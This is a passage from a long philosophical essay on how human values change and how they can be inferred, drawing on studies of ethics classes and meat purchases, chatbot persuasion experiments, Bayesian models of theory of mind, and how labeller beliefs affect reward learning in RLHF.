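A more serious difficulty is that the proposal ignores whether the later values are any good. Suppose a pill would make the man ecstatic about sorting gravel. His future self would rate a life of gravel at 20, so with the same weights he ought to take the pill. Pettigrew could let him give less weight to a self with worthless values, as Parfit did for the young man who expects to end up caring about status, but then the man needs a way to tell which values are worthless. Pettigrew has explained how to make a decision when values will change, but not how anyone could change them for the better.

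### Values picked up carelessly

Hanson thinks people should be much quicker to suspect that their values need changing. When he and Callard returned to the subject in December 2025, he began by arguing that people pick up their values the same way they pick up most of their beliefs: in a hurry, from parents or films, without thinking them through. If that carelessness is a reason to re-examine beliefs, it ought to be a reason to re-examine values too.

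In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, a post on his blog, Hanson writes that in his lifetime people around him have come to expect parents to pay far more attention to their children, and have become much less religious and patriotic. He thinks people largely copied these changes from others with prestige. Neither the old values nor the new ones came with detailed justifications, and older people had already heard and rejected the arguments people now give for the new ones.

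Besides checking values for consistency and working out their implications, Hanson suggests considering how much one's past investigations have changed one's mind. Someone who has often changed her mind a great deal should expect more large changes and look for methods that could produce them. She might even spend time with people whose values are very different from hers. Callard replies that people tend to hate those whose values differ so much from their own.

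Callard's main objection is that doubt tests for truth by discarding whatever fails. She says that people improve their values in the opposite way, by coming to appreciate more fully something they already value a little, and other things then fade into the background. She knows what keys look like when she searches for hers, but when she reads the French thinker Michel Foucault, she is prepared to find that her idea of what makes a good idea was wrong and that she has to learn a better one from the book.

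Callard and Hanson try this out on Hanson's own life. He used to want the usual marks of academic status and came to want them less, partly, he says, because he met high-status people and saw how little they seemed to get out of it. Callard thinks he never stopped caring about status, but discovered how much he cared about having real insights and now wants status only as recognition for them. Hanson sees no point in insisting on one description, since someone who updates on evidence raises some probabilities and lowers others, and values can shift in the same way.

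Hanson's argument is stronger. Disappointment with the lives of famous people is a reason against wanting to be famous, even if nothing better is available. Callard does not deny that people lose values, and she says her own book contains one example, though she has doubts about it. She thinks only that people have more direct control over gaining values than over losing them. That may be true as a claim about psychology, but it doesn't show that a person can have no reason to give up a value.

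Callard is more persuasive about how little consistency can achieve. She thinks that people who try to make their values coherent will eventually reach something they care about deeply and refuse to change it, so they will only tidy up their less important desires. Appealing to consistency also does little to change other people's values. An old man who loves the America he grew up in may find that his grandchildren don't care about it. He has no argument to offer them unless he can find an inconsistency in their values. But if they care about it even slightly, he may be able to show them more of what he sees in it.

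Hanson's parallel between values and beliefs therefore holds for the method of questioning one thing at a time. It also holds for experience, though Callard's emphasis on truth tends to obscure this. Jane's reaction to the quartet can surprise her just as snow on the doorstep can, and it need not follow from anything she valued before.

But the argument from carelessness applies less easily to values than to beliefs. If Callard finds that she had no grounds for thinking it wasn't snowing, she can suspend judgement and look outside. Suppose a woman realises that she values punctuality only because her father was strict about it. She has learned that she would have had different values in a different family, but it doesn't follow that punctuality matters less than she thought, and it is unclear what neutral starting point she could reassess it from. Copying a value carelessly is a fault only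 if there was something to get right. Callard makes a similar point when she says that one must already value having the right values to worry about having the wrong ones.

Disagreement also means something different for beliefs than for values. If two people go outside and only one sees snow, one of them is seeing wrongly. If Jane leaves the class loving Beethoven and a hard-working classmate leaves it bored, perhaps he missed something, but he may just be a different sort of person. Hanson names agreement among people with similar evidence as one test of belief, but he has no corresponding test for values to determine which of these two should change.

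### Discovering what one already valued

Another way to defend Hanson's parallel is to suppose that Jane's deepest values never change and she only finds out what they are. In his blog post, Hanson accepts standard decision theory, in which agents update their beliefs but never their preferences. He suggests that apparently new values may be new subgoals that serve unchanged deeper values. One candidate for the deeper value is a wish for the respect of one's associates, though he suspects few people would be happy to embrace it.

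In the earlier conversation on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson gives the example of a man who is sure he dislikes mushrooms. The man enjoys a lasagne and later a sauce, and learns each time that it had mushrooms in it. Finally he eats a plate of mushrooms and has to admit that he likes them. Hanson says the man would have liked them twelve years earlier if someone had put them in his mouth. The man has learned which of two possible people he is, the one who likes mushrooms or the one who doesn't.

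Callard compares this to telling someone who has just learned some geometry that she was always the sort of person who would believe the theorem. That may be true, but she still had to learn it. Callard distinguishes discovering a value one already has, perhaps in therapy, from acquiring a new one, which usually involves engaging with the thing one comes to value. But she doesn't reject every account of learning as discovery. Plato thought people learn mathematics by recollecting truths they knew before birth, and Callard says she could accept a similar account of values if it left enough room for what people can come to value.

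The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell develop the idea of discovery in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They note that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it and were disappointed. Such a person seems to have held a *belief* about her own values and corrected it. They suggest that the evidence comes from reward, roughly the brain's signals of pleasure and displeasure, and that people update on these signals as they would on any other evidence.

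In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste, and concludes that he values eating them. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values eating them. He then hears that they are healthy and raises his estimate, without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he realizes that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth. This explains much of his disgust, so he no longer treats it as strong evidence about his values.

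The last step is a familiar pattern in probability theory called explaining away. Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.3 that eating larvae really goes against his values, and 0.5 that he has an automatic aversion to insects. He treats these as independent. If eating larvae goes against his values, he is certain to feel disgust. If it doesn't, the aversion alone would produce disgust 80% of the time, and without the aversion he would feel none. Once he feels disgusted, his credence that eating larvae goes against his values should be:

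0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.58 ≈ 0.52

When he becomes certain that he has the aversion, it falls back most of the way:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.86 ≈ 0.35

This is a believable account of how people reason about themselves. If it is right, Jane can revise her view of what she values by the same rule that Callard uses for snow, which is the result Hanson wanted.

One objection is that talk of learning makes sense only if there is a fact to learn and one's beliefs tend to get closer to it. Jane's desires will shift as she listens and thinks, but they might keep shifting for the rest of her life, or depend on whether she happened to hear Mozart before Wagner. A man who loved politics at twenty and is bored by it at fifty may have changed without discovering anything.

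Wentworth and Lorell accept that people may only reason as though they had fixed values to learn about. They point out that someone can have beliefs about where his dog is even if he has no dog. So their account can correctly describe human psychology even if no such values exist. But then a person who updates perfectly on her feelings may not be getting closer to any fixed values.

The calculation also depended on the man's decision to treat his disgust as interference. He could instead have reasoned that evolution has given people an automatic liking for fat, treated the pleasant taste as interference, and concluded that his disgust showed what he really valued. Two people with the same feelings could disagree about this, and more feelings of the same kind would not settle it.

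Reward also does not bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A man who notices that he enjoys humiliating waiters has some evidence that he values it, but none yet that it is worth valuing. The same is true of Jane's enjoyment of music. If she loves the quartet by the end of term, the class may have revealed a value she already had, or twelve weeks of patient listening may have given her a new one. Everything she felt during the term is compatible with both explanations.

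## A university class on the ethics of eating meat

Unlike Jane, most students who meet a moral argument in class have not set out to acquire a new value. The argument may still change what they value, but earlier research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust gave some grounds for doubt. They found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

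Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested the question on 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. All three expected the class to change students' opinions. Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for his arguments for vegetarianism, also expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference in their purchases.

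For one week, about half of the courses' small discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that factory farming causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it. They discussed the article for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film advocating vegetarianism. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that people should give money to those in poverty instead of spending it on luxuries.

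About a week later, 1,032 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know anyone would look at their receipts. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both sets of groups. Afterwards the figure was still 52% in the charity groups but 45% in the meat groups. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the drop seems to have come from many students cutting down a little. The drop showed no sign of fading, and the researchers estimate it lasted at least several weeks.

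The researchers could not assign students completely at random, and every teaching assistant who led a meat group was a vegetarian. A second measure of behaviour also showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with plenty of vegan dishes, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used the voucher, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

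### With and without the film

The same researchers ran a follow-up with 730 students in 2019. All of them read Rachels, but only half of the discussion groups watched the film. In the other half, teaching assistants tried to keep the discussion fairly unemotional. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report that the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the class. The film made no detectable difference to this, and it didn't make students more willing to pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours (36% pledged with the film and 41% without it).

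The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, and compared them with 226 students who were not taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat before and after the class.

| | All purchases | Purchases of at least $4.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Class with film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| Class without film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| Not in the courses | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

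Without the film, the drop in all purchases was only just statistically significant, and the drop in larger purchases was not significant. The researchers conclude that students can change their behaviour without seeing the film. That may be right, but the evidence that students changed their opinions is much stronger than the evidence that they changed what they bought.

After the first study, Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel thought social influence had probably mattered most, the film's emotional impact second, and rational argument least. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. The follow-up is evidence against the idea that the teaching assistants' example influenced students, because students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut down about as much as those whose teaching assistants didn't. Classmates may still have influenced one another. The share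 of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, and in one group a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The pandemic prevented the researchers from following these students for a year or more. In a similar experiment that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to about 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Such a short-lived change is poor evidence that the students adopted a new value.

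### Changing beliefs without changing preferences

In the first study, students' opinions about meat only weakly predicted what they bought. The correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The correlation may be weak partly because a large frappuccino counts as a vegetarian purchase in the receipt data. But an opinion can clearly change without much effect on what a person does.

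Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs and preferences in two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* In the first, people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising, and some versions added official statistics showing a long-term fall. In one sample, Trump supporters rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a greater increase. Those who saw no correction averaged 4.17 and those who saw one averaged 3.31, but both groups liked Trump about equally. In the second experiment, people watched a presidential debate and then saw Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. A correction made his supporters' beliefs about unemployment more accurate, but five days later it had made no detectable difference to how they meant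 to vote.

Facts may still affect what people value. Support for a candidate is a preference that usually depends on many beliefs and values. A woman who supports Trump because of his views on taxes has little reason to abandon him when she learns that crime has fallen. She may also value honesty but not think one misleading claim matters much. In the Australian experiment *Does truth matter to voters?*, support for a politician fell when the fact-checks covered mostly false statements, but not when they covered equal numbers of true and false ones. We would expect this from voters who care about honesty among other things.

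People can also act differently without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to nearly 15,000 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to focus on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, though with only eight strategies they could easily have missed a modest one. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Some of the Riverside students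 may also have disapproved of factory farming for years and only now acted on it.

### Four reasons to skip the chicken

Suppose a student would get 3 units of utility from the taste of a chicken sandwich. Her credence that the chicken suffered badly is 0.5, and its suffering would matter 8 to her if she gave it her full attention. At the counter she gives it only half her attention, so it counts for 0.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 2, and she buys the sandwich. After the class, the case against the sandwich comes to 4 and she buys a salad. Any of these changes could have made the difference:

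| | Credence that the chicken suffered | How much its suffering matters to her | Attention she gives it | Social pressure | Case against the sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| She learns a new fact | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| She comes to care more | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| She applies a value she already had | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| She wants to fit in | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

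A student who did not care about animals before the class, and now cares about them for their own sake, has acquired a new final value. But Rachels does not obviously ask for this. He describes what happens on farms and relies on the idea that people need a good reason to cause suffering, which most students presumably accepted already. If his argument works as he intends, a student may come to avoid meat because of a new fact and an old value. Avoiding meat would then be a derived value, and Hume could explain the whole change the way he explained why a man stops longing for a fruit when he learns it tastes bad.

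A student might start to call factory-farmed meat unethical for any of the four reasons, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between them. A better experiment would measure each column of the table separately, before and after the class. Researchers could ask students how likely it is that a chicken on sale at the canteen lived in a crowded shed. To measure how much suffering matters to them, researchers could ask how much extra they would pay for a shampoo if buying it spared ten rabbits a painful test, a choice that doesn't involve meat and leaves no facts in doubt. If a student becomes surer about the shed but will pay no more for the shampoo, she has probably learned a fact.

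To test whether the class worked by drawing students' attention to animals, the researchers could put a picture of a hen on the menu for some students who have not taken it. If these students cut down on meat as much as those who took the class, students may only have needed a reminder of something they already cared about. To test for social pressure, the researchers could tell another group how many of their classmates had given up meat, without giving any arguments. Comparing what students buy when eating alone and with friends would also help, although social pressure can still affect people when they are alone.

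In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to a chatbot about American defence spending. The chatbot gave everyone the same facts but appealed either to pacifism or to saving public money. People whose own values matched the appeal tended to move towards the position the chatbot argued for, and the others tended to move away from it. The facts can't explain this difference, which seems to depend on the values people already held.

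Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, offer a way to estimate how much of a change in people's choices information can explain. They gave people a set of values to act on and some facts about three policies, and a persuader then tried to win them over to one of the policies. The researchers also worked out what a simple program with the same values would have chosen after the same conversation. When the persuader was an AI model that could see the person's values and what they knew, it succeeded 66% of the time, but the information it revealed would have led the program to choose the persuader's policy only 17% of the time. Some of this gap may come from how ties were handled rather than from rhetoric. When two policies looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader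 because they had nothing to lose.

In another experiment, Moore and colleagues surveyed people about their real values, then let them act on those values. A persuader could now succeed either by telling someone new facts or by changing what she cared about. Repeating the survey after the conversation would help distinguish the two.

### Being changed by an argument

Even if a perfect version of the experiment showed that the class had given some students a new final value, it would not show that they had revised their values rationally. A student might follow every step of Rachels's argument but change her values only because she finds her teaching assistant charming.

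The charity groups in the first study illustrate the problem. After reading Singer's case against luxuries, these students were *less* inclined to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than students who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that they may have reacted against the challenge to their way of life. But they may instead have realised how much Singer was asking them to give up, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Unlike resentment, the size of the sacrifice might be a reason to reject his conclusion, but the questionnaire answers would look the same in either case.

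One way to test whether reasons change people's minds is to remove the reasons and see whether people still change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this for beliefs in *Just the Facts*, where an AI model talked to people about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. The conversations lowered people's confidence in the theory by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the model was told to persuade without evidence or arguments. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference, although the experiment could have detected only large ones. So people seem to have responded mainly to the evidence and arguments, though they might have responded just as strongly to plausible falsehoods.

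That worry is more serious for moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle anyway, but the researchers say further analyses rule this out as the explanation. They describe the result as a change in moral values, which goes too far, since they measured judgements of particular acts. But it does show that a change can last even when the chatbot's side was set without regard to which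 side was right.

A Riverside class could test this more directly by giving some students Rachels's argument and others a bad one that is equally long and vivid, perhaps one that concludes from a single cruel farm that eating any meat is wrong. If both groups cut down on meat equally, the quality of the argument made no difference. The researchers could also tell students later that the canteen had switched to a farm where chickens live well. A student who gave up chicken because of the suffering should then object less to eating it. If she still refuses, she may have another good reason, or she may just have lost her taste for it.

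The film, like argument, can be a rational influence. A student may know that farm animals suffer but only understand what that means when she sees it, and Williams allowed that imagination can be part of sound deliberation. But she may also just be squeamish about blood, and feel the same about a film of life-saving surgery. A student can also be rational without buying less meat, because she might consider Rachels's argument carefully and find a good objection.

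Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat-eating partly because most philosophers who write about it think the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. If these philosophers are right, good reasoning should move students in only one direction, which makes its effects easier to measure. But someone who thinks they are wrong could accept every figure in both studies and still conclude that the class had misled its students. Nyhan and colleagues could check their participants' beliefs against crime statistics, but a researcher would have to decide how much a chicken's suffering ought to matter before saying whether the Riverside students' values had improved.

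## The shopper who picks up the wrong can

The Riverside receipts recorded what students bought but not why, and the reason for even a single purchase can be unclear. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it, much as Williams's drinker believed that the bottle of petrol contained gin.

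Someone who knows Ben can do better than guess. Suppose she is 90% sure that he came for tuna, and thinks that otherwise he came for anchovies. A shopper who wants tuna has a 5% chance of misreading the label and taking anchovies. To keep the sum simple, a shopper who wants anchovies always finds them. By Bayes' rule:

P(wants tuna, given that he takes anchovies) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.045 / 0.145 ≈ 0.31

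Her credence that Ben wanted anchovies has risen from 0.10 to 0.69, and her credence that he misread a label has risen from less than 0.05 to 0.31. If she had started 99% sure that he wanted tuna, she would still be about 83% sure of it, and would conclude that he had probably made a mistake. Most people would reason this way about a friend who has refused anchovies for years.

Further purchases help if Ben's mistakes are independent. If he takes anchovies again the next week, the first observer's credence that he wants tuna falls to about 0.02, and the second's to about 0.20. But perhaps the shop has redesigned its labels, and Ben now thinks the blue cans are the tuna. He would then make the same mistake every week until he opened one, and an observer would learn almost nothing new from the second can. Working out what he wants is much harder if she doesn't know what kinds of mistake he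 makes.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to explain what others do by what they believe and want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a computer model that infers both together. They give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But a stronger want can make up for a weaker belief, so he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If Harold arrives late at night carrying a book due back tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed and wants the night drop box.

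*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a later version of the model using a scenario about a hungry student. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck but walks past it and around a building to look at the other spot. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best and hoped to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

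The model considers many combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For each combination, it works out what the student can see at each point, how he should update his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take each step. It assumes that walking has a small cost and that he usually, though not always, does what has the highest expected utility. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs and desires, given actions) ∝ P(actions, given beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

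The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The student would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and he would not have turned back if he had liked Lebanese best.

Sixteen people rated the student's beliefs and desires in 73 such scenarios. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler model that assumed the student always knew where every truck was could not predict the belief ratings at all, and its correlation for desires was only 0.72. So an observer who ignores the possibility of false beliefs will also misjudge what people want.

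These figures measure agreement with other observers. Nobody could check whether the ratings were correct, because the student was a triangle moving across a screen. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which no rational student would have taken the path shown, though real people often take pointless routes. The model updates the student's beliefs as he walks but keeps his desires fixed. That is sensible for a trip to lunch, but it means the model would have to explain any change in his behaviour on the way as a change of belief.

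An observer's starting assumptions about other people can also be wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had some people choose between two ways to divide payoffs with someone else, while others predicted their choices. Nobody could misread a label here, but a generous choice could still come from kindness or from discomfort at being ahead. The predictors learned about individuals roughly as a Bayesian would, but they started out expecting people to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the choosers actually minded being ahead more.

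### Bets that fit more than one mind

More evidence could eventually settle what Ben wants. In other cases, no number of choices would be enough. Suppose an ice-cream seller will bet on rain as long as she stands to win at least £2 for every £3 she could lose. The obvious explanation is that her credence in rain is 0.6, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. But she sells very little on wet days, so an extra pound may be worth more to her then. If it is worth 1.5 times as much when it rains, a credence of 0.5 explains the same bets, because 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.5 × 3. Many other pairs work equally well:

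| Credence in rain | Value of £1 when it rains, compared with when it is dry |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | the same |
| 0.75 | half |

As long as the sums are small, all four rows predict the same answer to every bet on rain. Watching her learn doesn't help tell the rows apart either. If a falling barometer is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, seeing it fall doubles the odds of rain in every row, so the rows still predict the same bets.

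Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes the more general point that if beliefs and utilities are both subjective, a high value may mean that someone thinks a result is likely or that she wants it very much. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017), the philosopher Jean Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that choices don't reveal. For example, an observer could ask the seller whether she would rather receive £10 on a day that is certain to be wet or certain to be dry. She can't choose the weather, so nothing she buys or bets on will reveal the answer, and the observer has to trust what she says.

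Beliefs and utilities can be hard to separate in practice even when they can be separated in principle. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tests its method on artificial choices generated from known beliefs and utilities before applying it to the choices of language models. In the test, the estimates of both were imprecise, and errors in one tended to go with errors in the other. Expected utility multiplies the two together, so an underestimate of one can hide an overestimate of the other.

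### Why minds divide into beliefs and values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked in 2009 why people's preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. Dai's post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, credits Vladimir Nesov with the observation that the same preferences can come from different mixtures of the two. Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his proof, provides a simple example. Suppose someone has the credences and desirabilities on the left of this table:

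| | Credence | Desirability | Credence × desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Cloud | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The products in the middle add up to 1, so they could be treated as probabilities. Averaging them with the original credences gives the new credences, and dividing the products by the new credences gives the new desirabilities. A person with these new numbers is surer of sun than the original person and likes it less, yet the two would rank every statement about the weather in the same order. For example, both would rather hear "it will be sunny or rainy" than "it will be cloudy".

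The choice between such descriptions matters to anyone who plans to correct people's beliefs while leaving their values alone, although one commenter replied that it is uninteresting because it makes no difference to what anyone does. Dai's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI would work out what an ideal humanity would prefer, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones, while treating their values with much more respect. Unless there is a fact about where someone's beliefs end and her values begin, there is no right answer about what such an AI should correct.

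Commenters on the post gave several answers to Dai's question. One is that separating values from beliefs saves effort. Someone who described her preferences with two sets of probabilities would have to update both whenever she learned something, whereas someone with beliefs and values has to update only her beliefs. Another is that the separation helps people share information. If they put as many of their differences as possible into their values and start from similar beliefs, one person can tell another her conclusions without explaining all her evidence.

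A third commenter gave what is probably the best answer, that beliefs are more useful if they don't depend on what their owner wants. In the same way, a woman can use one map to find a bakery today and a dentist tomorrow, and can lend it to a neighbour who wants neither. An animal that wants very few things, such as a sea slug, may not need beliefs of this kind.

Another answer is that evolution tended to protect goals like food and sex from change, because animals that kept pursuing them left more descendants than animals that revised them. That might explain why people's final values often resist argument. It doesn't show that those values are right, and it fits poorly with people like Jane, who seem to acquire final values that evolution did not give them.

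Others in the discussion doubted that minds divide this way. If someone prods a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, it will bark less. One commenter said that the dog still values freedom from pain as much as ever and has learned that barking leads to pain. Another replied that some connections in its brain may simply have weakened, and that this could equally be called a change in how much it values barking. To compare the two descriptions, one could take the poker away, let the dog see that it is gone, and check whether the barking returns at once. If it does, the first description is better, since a belief about the poker would explain both why the dog barked less and why it started again. If the dog stays quiet for months, it may have formed a habit that fits neither description well.

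### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer who could separate beliefs from values would see only a small part of what someone cares about. De Font-Reaulx points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. He calls this the value generalization problem. An AI system that can affect many things needs to know how people feel about outcomes they have never faced, including disasters that have never happened.

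People often manage this easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. So he proposes that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A system that learned only from her behaviour might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It might offer her a second dose the next day, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would avoid a colleague with a cough. If it had an accurate model of her desire to avoid flu and her belief that the vaccine would help, it could predict both that she would get vaccinated and that she would avoid the colleague.

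De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus its impact on each of the other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

The impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x. In Miriam's case:

Impact(vaccination, flu) = [V(flu) × P(flu, given vaccination) + V(no flu) × P(no flu, given vaccination)] − [V(flu) × P(flu, given no vaccination) + V(no flu) × P(no flu, given no vaccination)]

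Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 0.20 to 0.05. Then the impact is (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = −5 + 20 = 15. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, r(vaccination) is 0, and vaccination has a derived value of 15. If she believed she was already immune, the two risks would be equal and the derived value of vaccination would be 0.

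The probabilities have to describe what vaccination would *cause*. Miriam may know that vaccinated people are mostly frail and catch flu as often as everyone else. If the formula only compared the two groups' flu rates, it would give the vaccine no value, even though she believes it protects whoever takes it. De Font-Reaulx therefore says a more careful version should use the chance that she would get flu if she were vaccinated.

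It is harder to reason back from Miriam's vaccination to what she wants. She may not mind flu much, and may have gone because her employer gave an afternoon off to everyone who got vaccinated. An observer needs some idea of how common such motives are, as with Ben and the anchovies.

The formula makes Hume's chain of reasons precise, with r as the value of whatever the chain ends in. But it doesn't explain where r comes from, how r could change or whether it could be mistaken. Miriam can use the formula to see why she should stop wanting this year's vaccine if she learns that it doesn't work, but not to decide whether she ought to care so much about her own comfort.

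So de Font-Reaulx's claim that values have a rational structure is convincing for derived values, which may well be most of the things people want. He admits that statistics can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will enjoy, and people often value music for its own sake. Nobody could have worked out from Jane's wish to be healthy that she would come to love a late Beethoven quartet. He also leaves open what an AI should do when a derived value rests on a false belief, as when people smoke because they think it is harmless.

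### What people believe when they judge a machine

AI developers face a version of Ben's case when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Typically, a human labeller watches two short clips and says which is better. From many such choices, the system learns a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. This function is meant to represent what the labeller wants, but her choices also depend on what she believes.

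One kind of belief concerns what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid that is supposed to reach some treasure quickly. In clip A it takes one step left, to the edge. In clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1, so a labeller who judged only what she saw would prefer A. Most people would prefer B because it makes more progress. But a labeller who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, would prefer A.

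If a system knows that the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes that the labeller knows this too, it will conclude that she likes having the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by scoring each clip as the reward for what happens in it, plus the labeller's own estimate of how well things will go from its last position:

Score = reward during the clip + labeller's estimate of the future from where the clip ends

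Suppose she estimates the future reward from the end of clip B at 6. If she believes the grid wraps around, she may estimate the future reward from the left edge at 9, so A scores −1 + 9 = 8 and B scores −2 + 6 = 4. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end and estimates its future reward at 2, A scores only 1. The reward for each step is the same in both cases. The system learns the rewards and her estimates separately, so it can keep the rewards and ignore her mistaken estimate. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips that end with her opponent's queen captured, although all she wants is to win.

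In a simulation, two artificial labellers wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. They chose differently, but the method recovered nearly the same reward function from each after about 15,000 comparisons. The method learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because the labeller's estimates of what would happen next then cancel out.

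This seems to do what was impossible with the ice-cream seller. It works because Marklund and Van Roy assume that beliefs affect the score only through where a clip ends. They also prove that the learned rewards will match the labeller's goals under certain conditions, including that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue. The artificial labellers met these conditions exactly, but real people may not.

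A labeller may also have beliefs about how capable the machine is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. A labeller who overestimates the car's skill may therefore choose the clip of the cliff road, and so train a clumsy car to take a route where it could drive off the edge.

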